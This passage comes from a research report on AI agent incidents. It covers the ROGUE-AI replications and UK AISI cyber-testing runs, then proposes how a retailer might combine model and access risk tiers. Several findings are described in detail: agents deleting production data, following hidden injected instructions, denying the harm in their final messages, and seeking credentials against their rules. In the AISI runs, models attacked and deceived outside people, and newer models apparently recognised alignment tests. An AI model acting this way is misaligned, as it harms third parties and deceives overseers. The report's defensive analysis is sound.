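| Hidden corruption | 29 | 23 |
| Financial harm | 10 | 19 |
| **Total** | **138** | **137** |

Deletion is the largest type in both versions, so that finding probably holds. The explanation for the rise is much less certain, because Halamish and Tokarev never measured permissions. They inferred the change in permissions from the fact that businesses had started using coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor's agent mode.

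Wider use could also explain the rise. If the 188 cases include the 27 earlier ones, at most 161 occurred in the six months from December, up to eleven times the earlier monthly rate. An elevenfold increase in the number of agents in use would produce that rise even if each agent were as risky as before.

Newer models are another possible explanation. The PocketOS agent, Cyera's lead example, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was only a few months old; Anthropic was still testing an early version in January. Better models also give people a reason to grant more access. Permissions and capability would then rise together, and a timeline could not separate their effects.

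People may also have become more willing to report accidents, especially once a few made the news. Reporting delays can distort a timeline further. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) notes that the 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026 did not all describe events from those months. Halamish and Tokarev don't say whether they dated cases by the event or by the report.

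A separate catalogue gives Cyera some support. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), incidents without an attacker rose almost sixfold, from 13 in 2025 to 77 between January and October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. If wider use were the whole explanation, both kinds should have grown at a similar rate. Something seems to have changed for accidents in particular, and letting agents run unattended is a reasonable guess. But security researchers were already publishing attacks in 2025, so accidents may just have been less fully reported than attacks that year.

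Halamish and Tokarev also observe that almost all the deletions involved a coding agent with shell or repository access and no confirmation step. The access is unsurprising, since most coding agents need it to do any work. The missing confirmation step could be more informative, but only if we knew how often agents without one cause no trouble. Cyera has an obvious interest in concluding that businesses need tighter controls on data. Its advice to require approval for irreversible actions is still sensible, because the PocketOS deletion finished before most people would have noticed it.

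### What incident reports should add

Most of the missing facts exist, usually in a developer's or deployer's logs. Public databases lack them because those databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which of these facts a report should include and which a company should keep for investigators. Wang and colleagues add several facts about the people involved. Together, these proposals would fill most of the gaps described above.

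| Field | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Whether harm follows a change of model |
| Each tool, with the actions and data it opens | How much the agent could reach |
| Whose credentials the agent used, and how it got them | Whether someone granted the access or the agent inherited or found it |
| Number of actions since the last human input, and any approval step | How autonomous the agent was in practice |
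| Whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm | How serious the outcome was |
| Prompts, tool results and the agent's actions, in order | Whether the event was an accident, misuse or an attack |

The credentials field matters most for comparing the access an agent was granted with the access it could reach. It would have distinguished PocketOS's over-broad token from a key that an agent stole, although a reporter might describe both as "the agent deleted the database". The ordered log would help settle disputes such as the one over Kiro, where Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much the agent was to blame.

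Full logs often contain personal or confidential information. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that reports include redacted logs and that companies keep the complete ones for a set period, or longer if an investigation needs them. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier access, such as access to accounts that can make purchases. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so the deployer's own records may be the only ones.

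To calculate incident rates, even from perfect incident reports, companies would have to count all the jobs their agents ran under each combination of model and access, including those without incidents. METR has called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That tracking would be far more useful if companies also counted the jobs without incidents.

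The retailer can begin with its own agents by recording near misses, along with the model version and the current version of the access inventory for every job. At 200 jobs a day, deployment B would give it 73,000 jobs after a year from which to calculate incident rates. However, one retailer will see only a few combinations of model and access, and serious harm should be rare in all of them. Until many companies pool such counts, researchers can learn more by recreating incidents as experiments and changing one factor at a time.

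## Holding one factor fixed: what controlled comparisons show

A researcher can separate the effect of access from the effect of the model by changing one and holding the other fixed. Two investigations from 2026 come close to doing this. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt reported incidents and ran the same models with and without the hazard that each report blamed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models the same internet access and found that they used it very differently.

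### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

The Texas A&M system, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a causal claim. The claim is that an agent with a certain task, working in an environment that contains a certain hazard, takes an action that causes harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tests the claim with two offline copies of the environment. One contains the hazard, and the other is a matched control, which differs only in lacking it. The hazard's effect on a given model is then

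P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

A positive result supports the report's explanation for that model.

ROGUE-AI uses AI agents for most of its work. The agents collected 253 reports and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, which led to corrections in 76 cases. The sources contradicted two reports outright. One report's headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an AI agent chose the action that caused the harm, and the system built 108 replications covering 96 of them.

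Before testing a model, ROGUE-AI runs a script that behaves as recklessly as possible. The script must cause harm when the hazard is present and none when it is absent. After each real session, a program inspects the files, database rows, sent mail or payments to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own account would be a poor substitute, because in 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied it.

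### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders, during a code freeze. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the report, it happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

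In the replication, an agent works in a repository under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. According to the README, the preview, test and production versions all use one database. The test suite begins by recreating the executives table, so an agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work erases 1,206 production records. In the matched control, the task, shell and code freeze are the same, but running the tests is harmless because they create their tables in a temporary database.

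Across five current models, agents erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence for the report's explanation, but the results differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna erased nothing in six sessions or in 60 later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol erased nothing in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erased the records in one of three. Most of the deletions must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Sol and Sonnet 4.6 ran inside their makers' own coding products, both asked for permission before making changes.

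The shared database made the deletion possible, and the choice of model largely determined whether it happened. The retailer's deployment B faces a similar danger from a stray production key. Removing the key would protect the customer records whichever model the retailer used. Choosing Luna might prevent this particular deletion, but Luna made other mistakes almost every time. One replication involves iCloud, Apple's storage service, which can leave empty placeholders on a computer for files it keeps online. Luna copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals in 28 of 30 sessions.

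### Harm with and without the hazard

Across all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of control sessions. Luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it.

The low rate of harm in the controls mostly results from the design. ROGUE-AI is supposed to reject any control in which even a reckless script can cause the harm, so a model had little chance of causing it there. The low rate confirms that the harm required the hazards, but the rate with the hazard present is more informative because a careful agent could have avoided the harm.

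Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. The 2% depends on which models the researchers chose, and they chose five current ones of broadly similar ability, so it doesn't show that the model hardly matters. If they had tested five copies of one model, the figure would have been close to zero, and including a much weaker model would probably have raised it.

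Some of the 75% may also come from how ROGUE-AI built the replications. To check the method, a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred at similar rates in the two sets, in 11 of 30 and 11 of 33 sessions. But the two versions matched for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the harm occurred with the hazard and not without it. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

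### Which mistakes depend on the model

The average also combines mistakes that nearly every model makes with mistakes that only some make. The researchers labelled each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision. The table gives the harm rate for each of the six main causes when the hazard is present.

| What the agent did | Replications | Luna | Sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
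|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a malicious tool or package | 13 | 49% | 73% | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Took a high-impact step without a needed check or limit | 19 | 32% | 43% | 29% | 44% | 43% |
| Left the scope of its task | 9 | 21% | 28% | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 10 | 21% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Followed instructions hidden in content | 43 | 7% | 9% | 0% | 22% | 28% |
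| Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| **All replications** | **108** | **18%** | **25%** | **19%** | **31%** | **33%** |

The rate of wrong-target mistakes barely varies between models, from 17% to 21%. Each model ran three sessions of each of ten replications, so these rates amount to five or six sessions out of 30. If every model made this mistake in all three sessions of the same two replications and in no others, the rate would be about the same, so the narrow range doesn't prove that all models make such mistakes in one session in five. It does suggest that the retailer couldn't avoid them by switching to another current model.

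Models differ far more in how well they resist hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of its sessions. The rate of breaking an explicit rule varies just as widely, from 0% for both GPT models to 30% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although that row is based on only eight replications. A deployer that knew only what the agent could access would miss a large part of the risk from these two causes.

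A separate test gives a possible reason for some of the differences. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to just before the harmful step, and let the same model choose again with one thing changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had seen the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, compared with 15 of 49 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and none of 34 for Luna. More information would presumably help Luna more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

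Adding information about the hazard reduced harm for every model. On the replications each model had repeated most often, the models received a note after every tool result describing the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the user's rule was much less effective than describing the hazard, with harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. These tests changed neither the agent's access nor the model, so a deployment's risk also depends on what the agent knows about the systems it can reach.

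### Newer and older models

The researchers later tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across 63 replications, it caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard (95% interval 9% to 18%), compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same set. Sonnet 5.5 also avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made, including the iCloud deletion.

This is moderate evidence that a newer model can be safer with the same access. The interval overlaps the best earlier model's result, and the 63 replications aren't a random sample. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others, and a setup error excluded the remaining 15. Sonnet 5.5 might have done better or worse on the ones the filter blocked.

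None of the five models had caused harm in 51 replications, so the researchers also ran those with older or weaker models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. In 23 of the 51, at least one of these models repeated the mistake without any change to the replication. Llama-3.1-8B repeated an incident in which an agent holding cryptocurrency sent a stranger about $441,000, whereas Luna never repeated it in 60 attempts.

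However, the weaker models were run mainly in cases where current models had already avoided harm. This procedure could find mistakes that newer models had stopped making, but not any they had started making. It shows that progress removes some dangers, but it doesn't show that more capable models cause less harm overall.

Another 16 of the 51 replications reproduced after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product detail. This brought the total to 96 of 108, the headline figure of 89%. In the main runs, the five current models had caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. The 12 that never reproduced include a version of Amazon's Kiro incident. Public accounts of that incident leave out most of what the agent saw before it deleted anything, so the failed replication doesn't settle the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times.

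### When a user confirms, and when agents can talk

ROGUE-AI also tested changes to permissions. When a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions (135 in total). The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for. Deployers can't expect busy staff to be as careful, as Anthropic's study of developers approving commands showed. These results show how much a good approval step could prevent, but the benefit depends on how well people check.

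Confirmation had an uneven effect on task completion. Luna completed the task in 7 of 27 confirmed sessions (26%), compared with 40% of sessions with no defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed it in 21 of 27 (78%), compared with 66%. The two sets contain different replications, so small differences between them tell us little. Even so, a retailer should check that an agent can still do its job when someone must approve its actions.

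Technical limits on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps, also worked well at first. With these limits in place, each model caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions. The researchers then wrote variants of the attacks that achieved the same end in a different form, and the rate rose to between 10% and 43%. In one, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the attacker asked for the balances in an attachment. A restriction that blocks one form of an action can lower a deployment's access score without preventing the harm.

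Another replication involved the message board that agents used in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Seventy Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked in separate containers. Half of them couldn't finish because they lacked a key that, according to a note, had gone to another agent. The configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for a key, the first 62 seconds after the run began.

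In the matched control, the configuration listed a read-only copy of some data instead of the board. The agents could still reach the board, but none of the 70 posted on it. Knowing what the agents could access was therefore not enough to predict what they would do. An impossible task and a visible way to ask for help also mattered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available.

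In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though their instructions prohibited messaging other workers, so the retailer shouldn't rely on a written rule to keep deployment B's coding agents apart. That share is higher than in the run without a rule, but this doesn't show that the rule backfired, because the prompt also contained a sentence about scoring that may have encouraged the agents to post. The replication was also much more limited than the original incident, since no agent obtained a key and the test didn't include the software flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet.

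### What these replications leave open

The harm rates of 18% to 33% apply only when a known hazard is present, because the researchers started from cases that had gone wrong. The replications don't measure how common such hazards are, so they can't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Suppose one in every 1,000 of deployment B's jobs contains a comparable hazard and the agent causes harm in a quarter of those jobs, a rate within the replications' range. That would mean one harmful job in 4,000, or about one every 20 days at 200 jobs a day. If the hazard appeared in one job in 100,000, the same agent would cause harm about once every five and a half years.

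Matched controls also test access less directly than their name might suggest. ROGUE-AI removes a hazard, which is often a feature of the environment rather than a tool someone granted. Some hazards, though, are clearly a matter of what the model can reach. In a replication based on an OpenAI agent's entry into Australian government health portals, a browser had a saved sign-in to a restricted area, which is access that a careful inventory would list. The five models used the sign-in in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

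An access inventory would probably not list an empty iCloud placeholder or a payment tool that expects amounts in a different unit. In those cases the agent has permission to act but misunderstands what its action will do. A good access tier would still show how much damage such a misunderstanding could cause, but not how likely it was.

### Seven models with the same internet access

AISI's investigation compared models while keeping access roughly the same. The institute measures how well AI systems can attack computers by giving them challenges on practice networks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs on two such networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

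In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The rate per run follows from AISI's counts. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine in 43.

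| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **8.2%** |

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did, a difference the setup alone can't explain. Open internet access did make the attacks on real targets possible, and Willison (2026) found them "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the lack of filters. AISI has since tightened access.

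The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the runs weren't independent. If all 78 had been independent and the two models equally prone to this behavior, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that Sol, too, probably found material that Mythos 5 had left behind.

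If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because of an earlier agent's messages, discounting them would leave four against Sol's one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, and even combined, their 44 clean runs are compatible with runs going wrong at a true rate of nearly 7%.

Some runs also used faulty prompts, which wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. That belief may have pushed agents towards the internet, as impossible tasks seem to have done in OpenAI's tests. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts, its rate would be too high for a fair comparison. But the prompts can't be the only cause, because agents also acted out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

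The filters mainly affect how well the result applies elsewhere. The retailer would normally use a public model with its filters on, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. The rate of nine in 43 comes from one difficult kind of task under permissive conditions, so it would be a bad estimate for deployment C.

### Ability or inclination?

AISI's follow-up avoided some of these problems by testing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with no connection to the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the exercise. They also examined the models' written reasoning to find out why some models did not try.

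| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
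| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Rates ranged from 0% to 60% across models in the same scenarios, which is strong evidence that the model matters for this kind of behavior. Capability alone does not explain the differences. The rate rises with each stronger model in OpenAI's series, from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra, but Mythos 5.1 made the attempt about 200 times less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

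GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead with the attack. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. A deployer replacing either model would want to know which reason applied, since only the second is likely to last as abilities improve.

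The low rates for newer Claude models may still be misleading. Those models suspected they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better behavior and how much better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate has a different problem, because the model concluded in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently had it believed the targets were real.

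The researchers also replayed the original incident from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target person and the internet were real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 sessions, although it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. The retailer therefore couldn't learn how an agent will act by asking it. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 sessions. They consider even that concerning, which is fair, but the instruction prevented most of the attacks, while the added information alone prevented none.

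This is almost the reverse of ROGUE-AI's result, where facts about the hazard helped more than a repeated rule. The accidents probably differ from the attacks in what the agent has failed to understand. An agent that runs a dangerous test suite often doesn't realise what the tests will do. In the attack, Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence about its target but, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, probably reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

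### Do more capable models resist prompt injection better?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which people sent 1.8 million prompt injection attacks to 22 agents. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, and agents' resistance had only a limited correlation with the size or capability of their models.

ROGUE-AI's 2026 results suggest that newer models resist known attacks better. In twelve replications of public prompt injection attacks on commercial products, the five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. However, the hidden text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the other 58 did not test the model's resistance. When the researchers restored missing details to eight of these attacks, five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini and between zero and four succeeded against each current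 model.

Being newer isn't the same as being more capable, however. Almost all the harm in ROGUE-AI's injection tests came from replications that didn't copy a public attack on a product. Developers may have trained their models against the famous examples, in which case resisting those would be little evidence that a model can resist new ones. Among the five current models, resistance also seems to depend on the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 30 times as much to test as Luna and completed more of its tasks, but it followed hidden instructions slightly more often (in 9% of sessions, compared with 7%). That difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign in it that Sol's extra ability protected it.

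Greater ability could make an agent more vulnerable to malicious tools and packages. Sol caused harm in 73% of sessions involving them, compared with 49% for Luna. In many of these attacks, the user asks the agent to install a component, and the agent causes the harm by following the setup steps correctly. An agent that is better at finishing the installation may be better at completing the attack. This explanation is plausible, but results from two models and 13 replications don't establish a trend.

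Restricting what an agent may install can prevent harm when the model's judgement fails. In one replication, an attacker changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recorded approval by the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked a digital fingerprint of the description before every call.

A model's capability tier therefore does little to predict its resistance to prompt injection. Most of the differences between models in these experiments are in propensity, which capability thresholds and access lists don't measure directly.

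### Which factor predicts which incident

The table combines the experiments with the earlier argument about misuse that needs only text. "Access" includes hazards an agent can reach, whether or not anyone meant to expose them.

| Kind of incident | Best predictor | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the wrong database, path or amount | Access and hazards in the environment | 17–21% across five models | Moderate; few replications |
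| Taking a serious step without a check | Access, especially a missing approval step | 29–44% across models; no harm in 135 sessions with confirmation across several kinds of incident | Moderate; the approver was ideal |
| Using a malicious tool or package | Access, especially what the agent may install | 49–73% across models | Moderate |
| Following instructions hidden in content | The model's tested resistance; access limits the damage | 0–28% across models | Fairly strong for differences between models |
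| Breaking a user's explicit rule | The model's propensity | 0–30% across models | Weak to moderate; eight replications |
| Contacting other agents | A channel the agent knows about, and an impossible task | 11 of 35 posted, compared with none of 70 in the control | Moderate; mostly one small model |
| Attacking outsiders to finish a task | The model's propensity, if it has a route out | 0–60% across eight models in simulation | Strong for differences; uncertain for real use |
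| Giving a person dangerous knowledge | The model's capability and safeguards | The harm needs no tools | By argument; these experiments did not test it |

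## Combining the two tiers

The retailer has one tier for its model and a separate tier for each deployment, but each deployment needs a single set of safeguards. Estimating expected loss is a useful first step in combining the tiers, because the model and the deployment's access affect different parts of the estimate.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average cost of harm over many tasks. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define tiers by expected harm and recommend numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. For an agent's accidents, the estimate multiplies four numbers:

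expected loss = tasks × chance of a hazard × chance of a wrong action when there is a hazard × loss per wrong action

A hazard is a condition that can cause harm if something activates it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this definition from an international standard and gives high voltage as an example. For a coding agent, a hazard might be a test suite that erases a live database.

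Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and meets a hazard in 0.5% of them, or 50. If it takes a wrong action in 20% of those, it makes ten harmful mistakes a month. Each mistake costs $200 in a test system, where someone has to rebuild a machine, and $200,000 in production. The expected loss is $2,000 a month in the test system and $2 million in production.

All of these figures are assumptions. A retailer that lost $200,000 ten times a month would soon switch the agent off, so the totals are useful only for comparing options.

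One option is to use a better model. In the Texas A&M replications, the five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with a hazard. The table uses the lowest and highest of these rates.

| Chance of a wrong action | Monthly loss in a test system | Monthly loss in production |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 16.5 × $200 = $3,300 | 16.5 × $200,000 = $3.3 million |
| 18% | 9 × $200 = $1,800 | 9 × $200,000 = $1.8 million |

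Replacing the worst model with the best cuts the production loss by 45%, while keeping the worst model but removing its production access cuts it by 99.9%. To match that by changing the model, the retailer would need one that erred in only 0.033% of hazards, or about one in 3,000.

This result assumes that a mistake does a thousand times more harm in production, and it doesn't hold for every kind of harm. In AISI's simulated attacks on outsiders, changing the model made a far bigger difference than it does here. Restricting access also doesn't help when a chat assistant gives someone a dangerous answer, because the assistant has no access to remove.

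Deployment C also can't do its job without production access. The retailer could still reduce the damage from a mistake, for instance by keeping backups under a credential that C doesn't have. If that lowered the cost of a mistake from $200,000 to $20,000, the expected loss would fall by 90%, twice the reduction from changing the model.

Two deployments can have the same expected loss even if one could cause a much larger single loss. An agent that loses $200 a thousand times a year has an expected annual loss of $200,000, and so does an agent with a 1% chance each year of losing $20 million. Only the $20 million loss could bankrupt the retailer. The retailer should therefore limit both the expected loss and the largest loss a deployment can cause.

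### Where multiplying misleads

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the agent is equally likely to make cheap and expensive mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 50 monthly hazards could damage production and the other 40 could damage only the test system. The average cost of a mistake is $40,160, so a 20% error rate, or ten mistakes, gives an expected loss of $401,600. But at that same error rate, the loss is $2,000 if all ten mistakes happen in the test system and $2 million if they all happen in production. The retailer can avoid this problem by estimating the expected loss from each kind of hazard separately and adding the results.

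A capable model can expand its own access, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but some of them could cause more damage.

Suppose the retailer removes production access, and the weaker model, which errs in 33% of hazards, never gets it back. Its expected loss is $3,300 a month. The stronger model errs in only 18%, but in 1% of its mistakes it finds a way into production. Its expected loss is

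9 × (0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $200,000) ≈ $19,800,

which is six times the weaker model's. The two models break even if the stronger one gets into production in about one mistake in 1,200. At nine mistakes a month, the retailer would wait about 11 years to see 1,200 of them. Its own records therefore can't show whether the stronger model is safer, and it has to rely on the developer's tests and on attempts to break out of a copy of the deployment.

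People can also widen a model's access. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate them into doing so, but even without manipulation, staff who see a model do well will probably connect it to more systems and check its work less often. They may also give it harder tasks, which could contain more hazards. A better model can therefore change every number in the calculation, including the number of tasks.

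The retailer can estimate what a lost database would cost, but has only a rough idea of error rates and almost no idea how often hazards occur. For risks that are hard to estimate numerically, Caputo and colleagues recommend sorting systems by representative scenarios, or by capability if that also fails. Assigning a few broad tiers is more honest than multiplying guesses to get a precise figure, but the retailer still has to decide how to combine the tiers.

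### Four combination rules

Suppose the retailer's model is above the developer's first threshold for biological weapons, which the retailer counts as Tier 2 of 3 for the model. Suppose also that someone has removed the stray key from deployment B. The access tiers are then 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

**Taking the higher tier** moves A up to Tier 2 and leaves B and C where they are. This rule is easy to apply and understand. But it assumes that the same number means roughly the same thing on both scales, although one concerns help with weapons and the other damage to the retailer's systems. It also assumes that every danger shows up fully in at least one tier. A model that can find unknown software flaws might be much more dangerous in B, which can reach a shared package service, than its Tier 2 rating on either scale suggests. And if a new model reached Tier 3, every deployment would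 be in Tier 3, and the tiers would no longer help the retailer decide which agents need the most attention.

A **two-way table** has a cell for every pairing of model tier and access tier, so the retailer can put a deployment in a higher tier than either input. This assumes that someone can judge each pairing sensibly. The table also treats all deployments in a cell as alike, which can put deployments in the wrong order. Suppose the line between two access tiers is a loss of $100,000 per mistake. An agent that could lose $90,000 and errs in 30% of hazards has an expected loss of $27,000 per hazard. An agent that could lose $110,000 and errs in 1% of hazards has an expected loss of $1,100 but falls in the higher access tier.

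The retailer could let a model's capability limit its access, for example by denying production credentials to any model above a certain threshold. This assumes that a more capable model is more dangerous with the same access. That is plausible for breaking out of a restricted environment, but the opposite may be true for accidents, since older and weaker models repeated some mistakes that current ones avoided in the Texas A&M replications. A cap could therefore force the retailer to run its live shop on a worse model.

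A cap based on a biology threshold would be particularly odd, because a model's knowledge of viruses has little to do with the risk that it deletes a database. Tests of whether the model breaks out of its environment or attacks outsiders would be a better basis. Even then, the cap would limit only the access the model is granted, so the retailer would still have to test the boundary.

A company can combine the two tiers by treating restricted access as a reason to omit the safeguards that a capable model would normally need, because the deployment supposedly can't reach anything important. This assumes that the harm requires access and that the restrictions work. OpenAI did something close to this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the restrictions failed.

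The rule works worst against harm that needs only text. Deployment A has the least access of the three, so the rule would provide the strongest grounds for omitting its filters against weapon instructions, which are the safeguards it most needs. The rule also gives no protection if someone steals the model's weights. It is defensible for a narrow purpose, such as measuring a model's full ability in a laboratory, if the testers have verified the isolation and someone monitors the test.

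### A two-way table with a floor

The retailer can fix the main weakness of a two-way table by adding a floor, a minimum set of safeguards that depends only on the model. The floor covers harm the model can cause with text alone. Restricting an agent's tools can make the deployment safer in other ways, but the floor always applies.

The table below is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether using it improves decisions. The weaker model is below the developer's weapons thresholds and has never got past network restrictions in tests. The stronger model is above the first weapons threshold and has got past such restrictions. The deployments keep the access tiers used above.

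| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Floor for harm that needs only text** | **Tier 1:** the model's ordinary refusals | **Tier 2:** filters against dangerous requests, always on |
| **A: chat assistant** (access Tier 1) | **Tier 1:** the floor is enough | **Tier 2:** the floor is enough |
| **B: coding agent** (access Tier 2) | **Tier 2:** review of code before release | **Tier 3:** also a separate key for each agent, a supervised escape test and live alerts |
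| **C: operations agent** (access Tier 3) | **Tier 3:** approval of actions that nobody can undo, and backups out of the agent's reach | **Tier 3:** also a short list of outside addresses it may contact |

Taking the higher of the two tiers would give the same result in every cell except B with the stronger model. That rule would put it in Tier 2, since both of its tiers are 2, but the table puts it in Tier 3 because the model might turn limited access into much wider access. Building a table is worth the extra work only if it captures an interaction like this.

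C stays in Tier 3 with either model. C already controls the live shop, so a stronger model could gain less additional access inside the company, but it could do more damage to outsiders. That is why addresses have an extra restriction.

The retailer should record the safeguards as well as the tier number. A with the stronger model and B with the weaker one are both in Tier 2, but A needs filters on its answers and would gain nothing from the code review that B needs.

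The two columns also combine findings that may not occur together. If a model knows a lot about biology but is poor at escaping from a restricted network, the retailer should use the stronger model's floor for all three deployments but leave B in Tier 2. If a model is good at escaping but knows little biology, the retailer would move B to Tier 3 and leave A in Tier 1. The retailer needs the specific findings in the system card because a single tier for the model wouldn't show which of these capabilities it has.

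If the developer isn't sure whether a model has passed a threshold, the retailer should treat it as though it has. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for measurement error, with larger buffers in higher tiers. This caution adds fairly little work for the retailer, which needs some extra filters for A and an escape test for B.

The developer usually supplies the floor for a model it hosts. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, it has to supply the filters itself. It could also accidentally weaken the model's refusals by training it further. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), further training on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safety training. A retailer that trained A on old customer-service chats should therefore repeat the refusal tests before relying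 on the original system card.

Setting the floor by the model alone is a simplification, because the users matter too. A dozen known employees are less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to build a weapon. Anthropic already gives verified organisations a less restricted model for this reason. But the retailer doesn't need such an exception, and it would have to vet its staff to justify one.

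The floor might also be too high for any safeguard to meet. Caputo and colleagues point out that if attackers can remove or get around safeguards, an extremely capable system may pose an unacceptable risk whatever safeguards its developer adds. The correct entry for such a model would be "do not deploy", even in A.

The table has no place for propensity, although many of the differences between models in the experiments came from it. The retailer can use that evidence to choose between models in the same column. If two models have the same capability findings and one follows hidden instructions much less often, the retailer should use that one for C. It shouldn't put C in a lower tier because of that result, which may not hold for new attacks.

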